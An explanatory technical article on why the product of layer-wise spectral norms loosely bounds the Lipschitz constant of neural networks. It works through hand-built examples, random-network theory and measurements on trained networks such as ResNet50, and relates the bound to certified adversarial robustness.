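# Looseness of Layer-by-Layer Lipschitz Bounds in Neural Networks

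## What is a Lipschitz constant, and why multiply layer norms to bound it?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a neural network, it measures worst-case sensitivity. If the constant is 5, a change to the input moves the output at most five times as far. Trained classifiers tend to get some inputs wrong even though they look the same as inputs classified correctly. A small enough Lipschitz constant rules out these adversarial examples.

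Nobody knows how to compute the constant exactly for a large network, so researchers bound it from above. They usually find the most that each layer, taken alone, can stretch any vector, then multiply the results. This product is always a valid bound and takes little compute even for very large networks, but it can exceed the true constant by many orders of magnitude. Many researchers therefore try either to compute a smaller bound for the same network or to build networks for which the product is close to the true constant.

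### The constant and the Jacobian

Write ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector v. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), the Bonn mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down a version of the Lipschitz condition in 1864, in a study of Fourier series. The function 3x + 7 has a Lipschitz constant of K = 3, and the 7 has no effect because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole real line because its slope grows without limit, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. A constant that holds for all inputs is called global, and one that holds only inside a stated region is called local.

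The Lipschitz constant of a linear map x ↦ Wx is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest singular value of the matrix W. The map turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the spectral norm is the length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis.

A nonlinear network is very nearly linear close to any one input. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input at x, and a tiny step δ from x changes the output by about J(x)δ. The Lipschitz constant K equals the largest value of ‖J(x)‖ over all inputs. To see why, call that largest value M. Where the Jacobian norm reaches M, a tiny step in the most-stretched direction changes the output by about M times the step's length, so K cannot be below M. Now take any two inputs and divide the straight line between them into tiny steps. Each step changes the output by at most M times its length, and the total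 change cannot exceed the sum of the sizes of these changes, so K cannot be above M. The line must stay inside the function's domain, a condition that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A network that accepts any vector always meets this condition.

The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so it has a kink at zero and no derivative there. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, handle this with Rademacher's theorem, which says that a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere. The maximum can then be taken over only the points that have one. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove a version that also covers the kinks, and they warn that software can return the wrong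 slope where a ReLU has its kink. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the deep-learning library PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of ReLU to 0 there. Such failures require very special weights, and almost every ReLU network is free of them.

### The product bound

A feedforward ReLU network with L layers multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₁, adds a bias vector, applies ReLU to every coordinate, does the same with W₂, and so on up to the last layer, which has no ReLU. The chain rule gives its Jacobian:

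J(x) = W_L · D_{L−1}(x) · W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁(x) · W₁.

Each D_k(x) is a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, with a 1 for each neuron whose input is positive and a 0 for each whose input is negative. The biases no longer appear, but they still affect which slopes are 1.

The norm of a product of matrices never exceeds the product of their norms, because each matrix can stretch what it receives by at most its own norm. And a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones has norm at most 1. So at every input x

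‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · ‖W_{L−1}‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so it is an upper bound on the largest Jacobian norm and hence on K. It no longer includes any information about which neurons are active together.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) derives the same bound without calculus. Multiplying two vectors by W_k leaves them at most ‖W_k‖ times as far apart. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so applying it to every coordinate does not increase the distance between the vectors. Applying these two facts at each layer in turn bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by the product of the layer norms.

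Scaman and Virmaux trace the first bound of this kind for a neural network to section 4.3 of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which named adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had found that tiny perturbations could fool image classifiers, so they looked for the instability in the weights of each layer and computed the layer norms for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They noted that a small product of these norms would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) still describe the product as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, though they say it can be overly conservative.

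Networks with other activation functions need an extra factor for each activation layer. Luo and colleagues list 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Ten GELU layers add a factor of 1.13¹⁰, or roughly 3.4, and a product that omits it is not a valid bound. With the sigmoid, the usual error is to use too large a factor. Scaman and Virmaux use 1, which keeps the bound valid but makes it four times larger for each sigmoid layer.

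### Power iteration

The bound requires the spectral norm of each weight matrix. A full singular value decomposition gives this norm but is slow. Power iteration is faster because it needs only matrix-vector products. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length 1. After repeating these steps a number of times, it uses ‖Wv‖ to estimate the spectral norm.

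Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value. The part along the top direction outgrows the others, until v points almost entirely along it. With singular values 2 and 1 and a starting unit vector split equally between the two directions, ‖Wv‖ begins at 1.581 and reaches 1.955 after one round and 1.997 after two. The estimate never exceeds the spectral norm, because ‖Wv‖ for a unit vector v is the stretch in one direction, and the spectral norm is the greatest stretch over all directions. Stopping early therefore gives an underestimate, and the errors compound when the norms are multiplied, so if the estimates for ten layers are each 2% too low, their product is 18% too low.

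The method takes little enough computation to run during training. A convolutional layer is also a linear map, but its matrix is enormous. Scaman and Virmaux avoid writing it out by using automatic differentiation to compute the gradient of ½‖Wv‖², which gives the result of the two multiplications. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) run one round per training step, starting from the previous step's vector. They say this adds about as much computation as one more example in the batch.

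Underestimating a Lipschitz constant is dangerous in a proof of robustness. Tobler and colleagues showed this with an existing certifier whose power iteration had a bug in the rescaling step. They took an ordinary network for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which leaves the true constants essentially unchanged. The constants computed by the certifier fell sharply. It then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and provably safe against perturbations of length 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of those images.

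Gram iteration avoids the problem because its estimate is never below the true spectral norm. It replaces W with WᵀW, repeats this step on the result until it has done it n times, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm). *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) presents it as a deterministic alternative to power iteration, whose outcome depends on the random start. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of test images with Gram iteration, only slightly fewer than the 95.76% certified by the older certifier with power iteration, so the calculation of the individual norms is not what makes the product bound loose.

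### Bounds from both sides

The product is an upper bound on K. A lower bound can be found by computing the Jacobian norm at many inputs, or the slope between many pairs of inputs, and keeping the largest value. An upper bound's looseness factor is the bound divided by K, and a factor of 1 means the bound is tight. Since K is usually unknown, published comparisons often divide by a lower bound instead, which may overstate the looseness because the search can miss the steepest place.

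Searching for the largest Jacobian norm is also difficult. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Jacobian is constant on each piece and gradient ascent on the norm has a gradient of zero. On a ten-layer network with two inputs, the largest norm Scaman and Virmaux found with simulated annealing, a randomised search, was 5.8, while a fine grid over the input plane gave 17.1.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing K exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two weight matrices and ReLU between them, which is why a bound is useful. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The Jacobian of such a network is W₂DW₁, where D is a pattern of on/off switches, one for each hidden neuron. With n hidden neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns. For the proof, they choose the two matrices so that every pattern occurs at some input and the squared norm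 of W₂DW₁ is a convex quadratic function of the switches. Finding the Lipschitz constant then means maximizing that function over the corners of a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-layer result to other norms. With three layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out good estimates for particular trained networks, which the better estimators aim to provide.

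### What a loose bound costs

A classifier computes one score per class and answers with the highest. Suppose that the top score leads the runner-up by a gap m, and that B is any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the map from inputs to scores. A perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most B‖δ‖. The worst such move lowers the leader and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, which closes the gap by √2 · B‖δ‖. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

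‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · B).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, in the form that Tsuzuku and colleagues proved. Because B is in the denominator, a bound that is 100 times too large shrinks the radius by the same factor.

Suppose a three-layer network has spectral norms of 4, 5 and 10, so the product bound is 200, but its true Lipschitz constant is 2. It gives an image a top score of 9.0 and a second-highest score of 6.2. With the true constant, the certified radius is 2.8 / (√2 · 2), or 0.99. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius covers changing one pixel almost completely from black to white. With the product bound, the radius is 0.0099, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps of grey in a single pixel. Certificates for real networks have been smaller still, and Tsuzuku and colleagues remark that earlier ones based on global constants were orders of magnitude smaller than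 the rounding of pixel values, even for small networks.

When comparing classes i and j, one can tighten the bound slightly at the last layer by replacing √2 · ‖W_L‖ with the distance between rows i and j of W_L, which is never larger. Tobler and colleagues certify this way, but their bound still multiplies the norms of the earlier layers.

Even a loose bound does not reliably leave room for rounding error, which the formula ignores by assuming exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs that violated the certificates of three ordinary image models, though only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When he altered the biases of the MNIST model to amplify rounding, 24 test images had false certificates at the standard radius of 0.3.

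Tightening B can raise the certified radius to at most m / (√2 · K), which is 0.99 in the example. A local constant, valid on a region around the image, may allow a larger radius, up to the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Any radius larger than that would require different weights.

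## Why does the product exceed the true constant?

The product of the layer norms equals the true Lipschitz constant only if every layer in turn can stretch some small change to the input by the most that layer allows. Usually no such change exists. The layers may stretch different directions most, or the neurons needed to pass the change on may never be active at the same time. The product also depends on how the weights are scaled, so two networks that compute the same function can have very different products. All of these effects occur even in networks small enough to check by hand.

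### Misaligned directions

Write diag(a, b) for the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate of a vector by a and the second by b. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases, and give it the weights

W₁ = diag(2, ½) and W₂ = diag(½, 2).

Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But W₁ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and W₂ reverses both changes. The network therefore computes (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)), which has Lipschitz constant 1. A stack of k such pairs, with ReLU between them, computes the same function because ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. The true constant stays at 1 while the product bound grows to 4ᵏ, which is more than a million for ten pairs.

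According to Scaman and Virmaux, the product is exact only if each activation layer maps the first singular vector of one weight matrix, the direction of its most stretched output, to the first singular vector of the next, the direction that matrix stretches most. ReLU can do little to align these directions. Its matrix of slopes can only set coordinates to zero, and doing this to a nonzero coordinate shortens the vector, so some of the stretch is lost.

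For a ReLU network, K therefore equals the product exactly when there is an input x and a direction v such that W₁ stretches v by its maximum factor, every neuron that v affects is on at x, W₂ stretches W₁v by its maximum factor, and so on to the last layer. Otherwise, K is strictly smaller, because a ReLU network has only finitely many activation patterns. In the example, W₁ stretches (1, 0) most and W₂ stretches (0, 1) most, so no input meets the condition.

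Misalignment can also be partial. If both layers are diag(2, ½), with a rotation between them and no ReLU, the product of their norms is 4 at any angle. The norm of the whole map is also 4 with no rotation, so the product is exact, but it falls to 2.99 at 45 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. A layer whose singular values are all equal stretches every direction by the same amount, so rotating its input doesn't change the norm of the whole map. Orthogonal layers are useful because they have this property.

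Researchers generally expect misalignment in practice. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, write that the directions of greatest expansion will typically not line up from layer to layer, especially with nonlinear activations. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, call the product for two layers overly pessimistic for the same reason. They also show that, for the same total size of weights, a layer tends to have a larger spectral norm when a few of its singular values dominate. The product includes this full norm, although the layer stretches only changes close to a few directions by that much.

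Scaman and Virmaux calculated how far random misalignment between layers would lower the true constant below the product. Suppose each layer stretches one direction far more than any other, and the output direction u of one layer and the preferred direction v of the next are independent random unit vectors with n coordinates. Without an activation, the overlap between u and v shrinks towards zero as n grows. ReLU can increase the overlap by switching off exactly the neurons where uᵢvᵢ is negative, leaving only the positive terms. For large n, the coordinates behave like independent Gaussian variables with variance 1/n, so the average of |uᵢvᵢ| is 2/(πn) and the sum over all n coordinates is about 2/π. The positive terms make up half of that sum, so the overlap with ReLU tends to 1/π, or about 0.32.

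Even with the best possible pattern of switches, each activation layer loses a factor of about π. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so it loses a factor of about π⁴, or roughly 97.

This is an idealised case, and Scaman and Virmaux describe it as the best improvement that accounting for alignment can give. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the second singular value. If it is a quarter of the first in every layer, their general theorem guarantees a reduction to only 0.78 of the product per activation layer, which makes the bound about 2.7 times smaller over four activation layers. Luo and colleagues add that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers in real networks are not independent, so this calculation does not directly give the looseness of a trained network.

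### Activation patterns that never occur

Two hidden neurons are enough to compute either the absolute value or the identity:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

In both networks, the incoming weights 1 and −1 form a column with norm √2. The outgoing weights are (1, 1) for |x| and (1, −1) for x, and both have norm √2. The product is therefore 2 for each network, while the true constant of each function is 1. The first layer can stretch a change by √2 only if both neurons pass it on, but they are never on together because one is on for positive x and the other for negative x.

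The bound is loose for somewhat different reasons in the two networks. If both neurons in the network for x could be on at once, its slope would be 1 + 1 = 2, which equals the product, but no input turns both on. In the network for |x|, having both neurons on would give a slope of 1 − 1 = 0. The first layer's output direction in that network, (1, −1), is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction that the second layer stretches most, and this misalignment alone rules out a slope of 2.

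A method that tries every on/off pattern without checking which ones can occur therefore gives the correct constant of 1 for |x| but a loose bound of 2 for x. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) found the same contrast in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. Maximizing over all patterns was exact for their |x| network but gave 2 for another network with a true constant of 1, because two of that network's hidden neurons could not both be on.

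No other choice of weights brings the product below 2 for |x| or x, at least with one hidden layer. Far to the right, only neurons with positive incoming weights contribute to the slope. Each contributes its incoming weight times its outgoing weight, and these contributions must add up to 1. Far to the left, only neurons with negative incoming weights contribute, and their contributions must add up to −1 for |x| or 1 for x. The absolute values of all the contributions therefore add up to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two layer norms is at least as large as that sum.

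Huster and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks of any depth, but with distances measured by the largest coordinate (the max norm). They define a function's intrinsic variability as the sum of all the rises and falls in its slope along a straight line, plus the size of the slope at each end. For |x| it is 4, because the slope rises by 2 and has size 1 at each end. A network with product k has an intrinsic variability of at most 2k, so every ReLU network that computes |x| has a product of at least 2.

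The gap is much larger for a wavy function. The sine has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but in each full period its slope falls from 1 to −1 and rises back to 1, which adds 4 to the variability and hence 2 to the smallest possible product. Some of the looseness therefore comes from using ReLU to compute a function that bends back and forth, and no choice of weights can remove it.

Huster and colleagues say that their limit also holds for the Euclidean norm, but they rely on the claim that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its max norm. That claim is false for a column of two ones, which has a spectral norm of √2 and a max norm of 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument above holds for the Euclidean norm, but it covers only one hidden layer.

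### Dead neurons and biases

A neuron that is off at every input contributes nothing to the function, but its weights still count in the product. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, give the example

ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)).

The inner ReLU's output is never negative, so multiplying it by −1000 never gives a positive number, and the outer ReLU always returns 0. The true constant is therefore 0, but the product is a million, which makes the looseness factor infinite.

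A neuron may also be off for all the training data but on for other inputs. Suppose a network contains ReLU(1000h) and h is negative for every training image. Some other input may still make h positive, and the ReLU's output then rises with a slope of 1000 in h. A global bound has to account for that slope. The true global constant can therefore be larger than the slopes at the training data would indicate, and a tighter global bound would not remove this excess.

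Biases determine where each neuron switches on, but they don't appear in the product. With only one linear layer, this omission doesn't loosen the bound. Kuang and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.1) that the product is exact for a square weight matrix W with one activation layer before or after it. The proof relies on an input at which every neuron is at its steepest slope. If the activation comes first, one can set each coordinate separately, allowing for the bias. If it comes after W, one has to solve Wx + b = (z, z, …, z), where the activation is steepest at z. This is possible whenever W is invertible, as almost every square matrix is. At that input the Jacobian is W times the steepest slope, so its norm equals the bound.

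For one linear layer followed by ReLU, the product equals the true constant if some input turns on every neuron. Such an input always exists when the matrix is square and invertible, but it may not exist otherwise. For example, the first half of the network for |x| sends x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). The product is √2, but the true constant is 1 because no input turns on both neurons.

The guarantee no longer holds when a second linear layer follows the activation. For Theorem 2.2, Kuang and colleagues use a network with one input, one output and an even number d of hidden ReLU neurons. All the incoming weights are 1, and the outgoing weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both layers have norm √d, so the product of the norms is d whatever the biases are.

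If every bias is 1, the neurons cancel in pairs, so the output is always 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, the neurons with outgoing weight −1 switch on at x = −1, and those with outgoing weight 1 switch on at x = 1. Between these points, only the d/2 neurons with outgoing weight −1 are on, so the slope is −d/2. With 100 neurons, changing the biases alone moves the true constant from 0 to 50, while the product stays at 100.

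The theorem also covers tanh, with a construction in which the product is again d and the true constant changes from 0 to at least 0.29d. The effect is even stronger with sine as the activation. If d neurons each compute sin(x) and the output is their sum, the slope at x = 0 is d, so the product equals the true constant. Adding a bias of π to half of the neurons turns their sin(x) into −sin(x). The sum is then zero while the product is still d, so the bound is infinitely loose.

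Any bound computed without the biases must therefore be large enough for the worst possible biases. For the ReLU network, such a bound cannot be below d/2, even when the function is constant. Kuang and colleagues point out that this also applies to several of the more compute-intensive bounds that researchers calculate after training.

### Rescaling without changing the function

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c · ReLU(z). Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore does not change the function the network computes. This diagonal rescaling can greatly change the layer norms.

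In a network with two hidden neurons and identity weight matrices, the product is 1. Rescaling the first neuron by 2 and the second by ½ turns the matrices into diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), the misaligned pair from the beginning, and raises the product to 4. Rescaling by 1000 and 1/1000 would raise it to a million. Kuang and colleagues state the general result as Theorem 2.4, which says that every ReLU network has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large product. The construction needs a hidden layer with at least two neurons in use. If only one neuron is in use, or the whole layer is rescaled evenly, one norm grows by the same factor by which the next one shrinks, so the product stays the same.

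The looseness factor thus depends on the weights and not only on the function they compute. Kuang and colleagues caution that the ease of constructing bad examples does not mean the bound is bad in every case.

Rescaling can also remove looseness. The misaligned pair becomes two identity matrices again if one reverses the factors, and then the product is exact. The network for |x| cannot be repaired in this way. If one rescales its two neurons by a and b, the product becomes

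√(a² + b²) · √(1/a² + 1/b²) = √(2 + a²/b² + b²/a²).

The sum of a²/b² and b²/a² is at least 2, and equals 2 only when a = b, so the product is also at least 2. The calculation doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, and the answer for x is the same.

For each network, the table gives the smallest product that rescaling can achieve and the largest Jacobian norm over all on/off patterns, including patterns that never occur. The last two rows use the network from Theorem 2.2 with four hidden neurons.

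| Network | Product | Smallest product after rescaling | Largest norm over all patterns | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, ½), then diag(½, 2) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Four neurons, equal biases | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Four neurons, alternating biases | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

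Rescaling helps only in the first row. In a large trained network, the best rescaling factors are not obvious from the weights, so one has to search for them with an optimizer.

### Why the excess compounds with depth

Cut a deep network into k consecutive blocks. Let Kᵢ be the true constant of block i, and suppose that its product bound is cᵢ times too large. The product bound for the whole network is then

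(c₁ ⋯ c_k) · (K₁ ⋯ K_k).

The true constant K of the whole network is at most K₁ ⋯ K_k, because each block i stretches a change by a factor of at most Kᵢ. The network's looseness factor is therefore at least c₁ ⋯ c_k. It may be larger, because the blocks may not be aligned with one another.

Small errors can make this number large. If each of 50 blocks has a bound 10% too high, the bound for the network is at least 117 times too high. Applying the two-neuron network for |x| ten times in a row still gives |x|, with a true constant of 1, but the product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. However, if every layer of a network satisfies the equality condition at one common input, the looseness factor is 1 regardless of depth.

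*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) studies networks that approximate x² for x between 0 and 1, a less artificial case in which the true constant is also known. The networks are built from a hat function, which rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and then falls back to 0 with slope −2. Applying the hat repeatedly produces zigzags with more and more teeth. The network divides the first zigzag by 4, the second by 16, and so on, and subtracts them from x. The result approaches x² very quickly as the number of layers grows.

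| Hidden layers | Product (max norm) | True constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 33 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 129 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 513 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 2,049 | 1.98 |

With six hidden layers, the bound is about 1,000 times the true constant. The true constant approaches 2, the steepest slope of x² on this interval, while each additional layer makes the product almost four times larger.

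Two of the causes described above apply here. First, each hat uses a pair of neurons that are never on together, just as in the network for |x|, so a layer with a max norm of 4 steepens the zigzag only by a factor of 2. Second, the network divides each zigzag by a power of 4 before adding it to the output, but a separate neuron carries the running total forward with weight 1, and this larger weight accounts for most of the last layer's norm. The product therefore multiplies the zigzag's steep weights by a weight from a different path through the network.

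The product also depends on the formula used for the hat. The networks in the table use 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x). Pintore and Després also tried ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), which gives the same values between 0 and 1. This raises the max norm of the layers in the middle of the network from 4 to 8, so each added layer multiplies the product by about twice as much, even though the approximation to x² is the same.

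## How large is the gap in random and trained networks?

Small hand-built networks show that the product can exceed the true constant by any factor, but not how large the factor is in practice. Before training, a network's weights are random, so we can use probability theory to estimate both the product and the true constant. For trained networks, researchers have to compare the product with an empirical lower bound on the true constant, the largest Jacobian norm they can find.

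### The product for random weights

He initialization, a common way to set the starting weights of a ReLU network, draws each entry of an N × N weight matrix W independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/N. With this variance, a layer preserves the squared length of any fixed vector x on average. Each coordinate of Wx is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2‖x‖²/N, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which halves the mean square to ‖x‖²/N. Summing over the N coordinates gives ‖x‖².

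The spectral norm is larger because it measures the most-stretched direction, not a typical one. For a large N × N matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ, it is close to 2σ√N, which here is 2√2, or about 2.83. The product of the spectral norms of twenty such layers is (2√2)²⁰ = 2³⁰, or about a billion, even though the average squared length of a fixed vector doesn't change.

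Two of the causes from the previous section account for this factor of a billion. The matrix stretches a typical vector by √2, half its maximum stretch, so misalignment loosens the bound by a factor of 2 per layer, or about a million over twenty layers. ReLU then sets about half of the neurons to zero, which loosens the bound by another factor of √2 per layer, or about a thousand over twenty layers.

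A complete network also has a first matrix, from d inputs to N neurons, and a last one. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, study networks with a single output whose last-layer weights have variance 1. If N is much larger than d, the first matrix then has a norm of about √2 and the last about √N. With L hidden layers, the product is therefore about

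√2 · (2√2)^(L−1) · √N.

### The true constant of a random network

An average says little about the worst case, and in principle a random network could be very steep somewhere.

For random networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons, Geuchen and colleagues proved that the true Lipschitz constant lies with high probability between √d/(4√2) and C√d, for a fixed C. This holds for almost any width and any distribution of biases. The layer-by-layer product is about √(2N), so it exceeds the true constant by a factor that grows like √(N/d). With 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, that factor is of order 10. The gap arises because, for any one pattern of active neurons, changes to the input can move the hidden layer's output only within a subspace of at most d dimensions. The last layer's weight vector has length √N, but its component in that subspace has length only about √d, so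 adding hidden neurons makes the vector longer without making the function steeper.

Their proof of the lower bound compares the network with the linear one left after removing ReLU. Removing ReLU can reduce the Lipschitz constant. For example, the two-neuron network for |x| becomes x − x = 0. With one hidden layer, however, the ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is always at least half the linear network's. Far out in the linear network's steepest direction, only neurons with a positive incoming weight along that direction contribute to the slope. Far out in the opposite direction, only those with a negative one do. The two slopes add up to the linear network's slope, so at least one of them must be at least half its size. This argument fails with two hidden layers.

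For deeper networks, Geuchen and colleagues proved a lower bound of √d/4 and an upper bound containing the factor (3√2)^L. Because the upper bound was exponential in depth, it left open whether the true constant grows with depth as the product does.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) showed in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that the true constant of a very wide random ReLU network without biases stays within fixed factors of √(d · ln(eL)), where e is about 2.718. The table compares how this expression and the product grow as square layers are added to a network with one hidden layer.

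| Hidden layers | Growth of the product | Growth of √ln(eL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 32,768 | 1.8 |
| 21 | 1.07 billion | 2.0 |

The logarithm appears because the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over many inputs. With all the weights fixed except those of the last layer, the slope at an input x in a given direction is the inner product of the last layer's Gaussian weights with some vector V, whose length stays near 1 at any depth. The slope at any one input is therefore roughly a standard Gaussian number, and the maximum of M independent standard Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln M). Without biases, it is enough to consider inputs of length 1, because scaling an input by a positive number doesn't change the Jacobian. Inputs about 1/L apart have clearly different vectors V, and the unit sphere has room for roughly L^d such inputs. Since the logarithm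 of L^d is d · ln L, the steepest slope is of order √(d · ln L). A deeper network is no steeper at a typical input, but its slope varies faster between inputs, so its maximum slope is larger.

An earlier version of the paper left a logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested how to close it and drafted the proof, which Dirksen and colleagues checked and rewrote.

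The theorem requires the width N to be at least a constant times d · L⁶ · ln(eL). For 21 hidden layers, that means more than 300 million neurons per layer for every input coordinate. No real network is close to that wide, so the last row of the table describes a limit, rather than a network anyone has run. The slope at a single fixed input is of order √d at any depth under a much weaker condition, that N exceeds a constant times L² · ln(eL).

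Biases can't make the true constant smaller, because far from the origin they become negligible and the network behaves like its zero-bias version. They may make it larger. For Gaussian biases, Dirksen and colleagues proved an upper bound of order √d · (√L + √ln N). They don't know whether the √L term is necessary, but it is tiny compared with 2.83^L.

The theorem also covers the max norm, which lets every input coordinate change by the same small amount. The true constant is then of order d · √ln(eL), which again grows very little with depth. The product bound is much looser than with Euclidean distances. The corresponding matrix norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, about 1.13 · √N for a wide square layer under He initialization, so twenty layers of width 1,000 would contribute a factor of more than 10³¹.

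### Trained networks

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the product of layer norms and an empirical lower bound through training. The lower bound was the largest Jacobian norm at the training inputs. They computed the product with separate rules for normalization layers and residual connections.

In small networks the gap is modest, and training doesn't always widen it. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a dataset where each input has 40 numbers. With 256 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the product grew 66-fold, so the ratio of the product to the lower bound hardly changed. With 65,536 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the product 10-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value.

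Depth matters more. In the trends that Khromov and Singh fitted for networks with up to five hidden layers of 64 neurons, doubling the depth multiplies the ratio by about 7 before training and by about 2.5 after training. The trends were fitted to only a handful of depths.

The gap is far larger in ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers. Khromov and Singh trained three copies on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, for 90 epochs (passes through the data). The product was already about 10²⁷ before training. During training, it reached about 10⁴⁰ times the lower bound. A certified radius based on this product would be too small to be useful.

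A large starting value is unsurprising for a network this deep. Fifty square layers under He initialization would have a product of 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², and ResNet50 also has residual connections and normalization layers, which add factors of their own. Changes in the function do not easily explain the later growth, because in the fitted trends the product grows by a factor of about 19 between epochs 60 and 90, while the lower bound grows by a factor of only 1.2.

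A loose bound could still be useful for comparing networks if it rose and fell with the true constant, and sometimes it seems to. Khromov and Singh trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images. Both the lower bound and the product rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell. But when they penalized the lower bound while training a small network on MNIST1D, the product barely changed, even though the network did better on test data.

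They also measured a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, but could give only a lower bound. Standard attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant, so multiplying the layers' constants gives no finite upper bound.

### What an empirical lower bound can miss

The search may have missed the steepest inputs, which would make the lower bound too low and explain part of the 40-order-of-magnitude gap. Khromov and Singh ran several checks to see how much of the gap this explains.

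The lower bound for ResNet50 uses only 200,000 of the ImageNet training images. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing one for every image would take almost as much computation as training the network. For ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family, the bound was computed on the full set. Random subsets of 200,000 images gave a lower bound of 249 on average, about 11% below the value for all the images, and an error of this size doesn't matter here.

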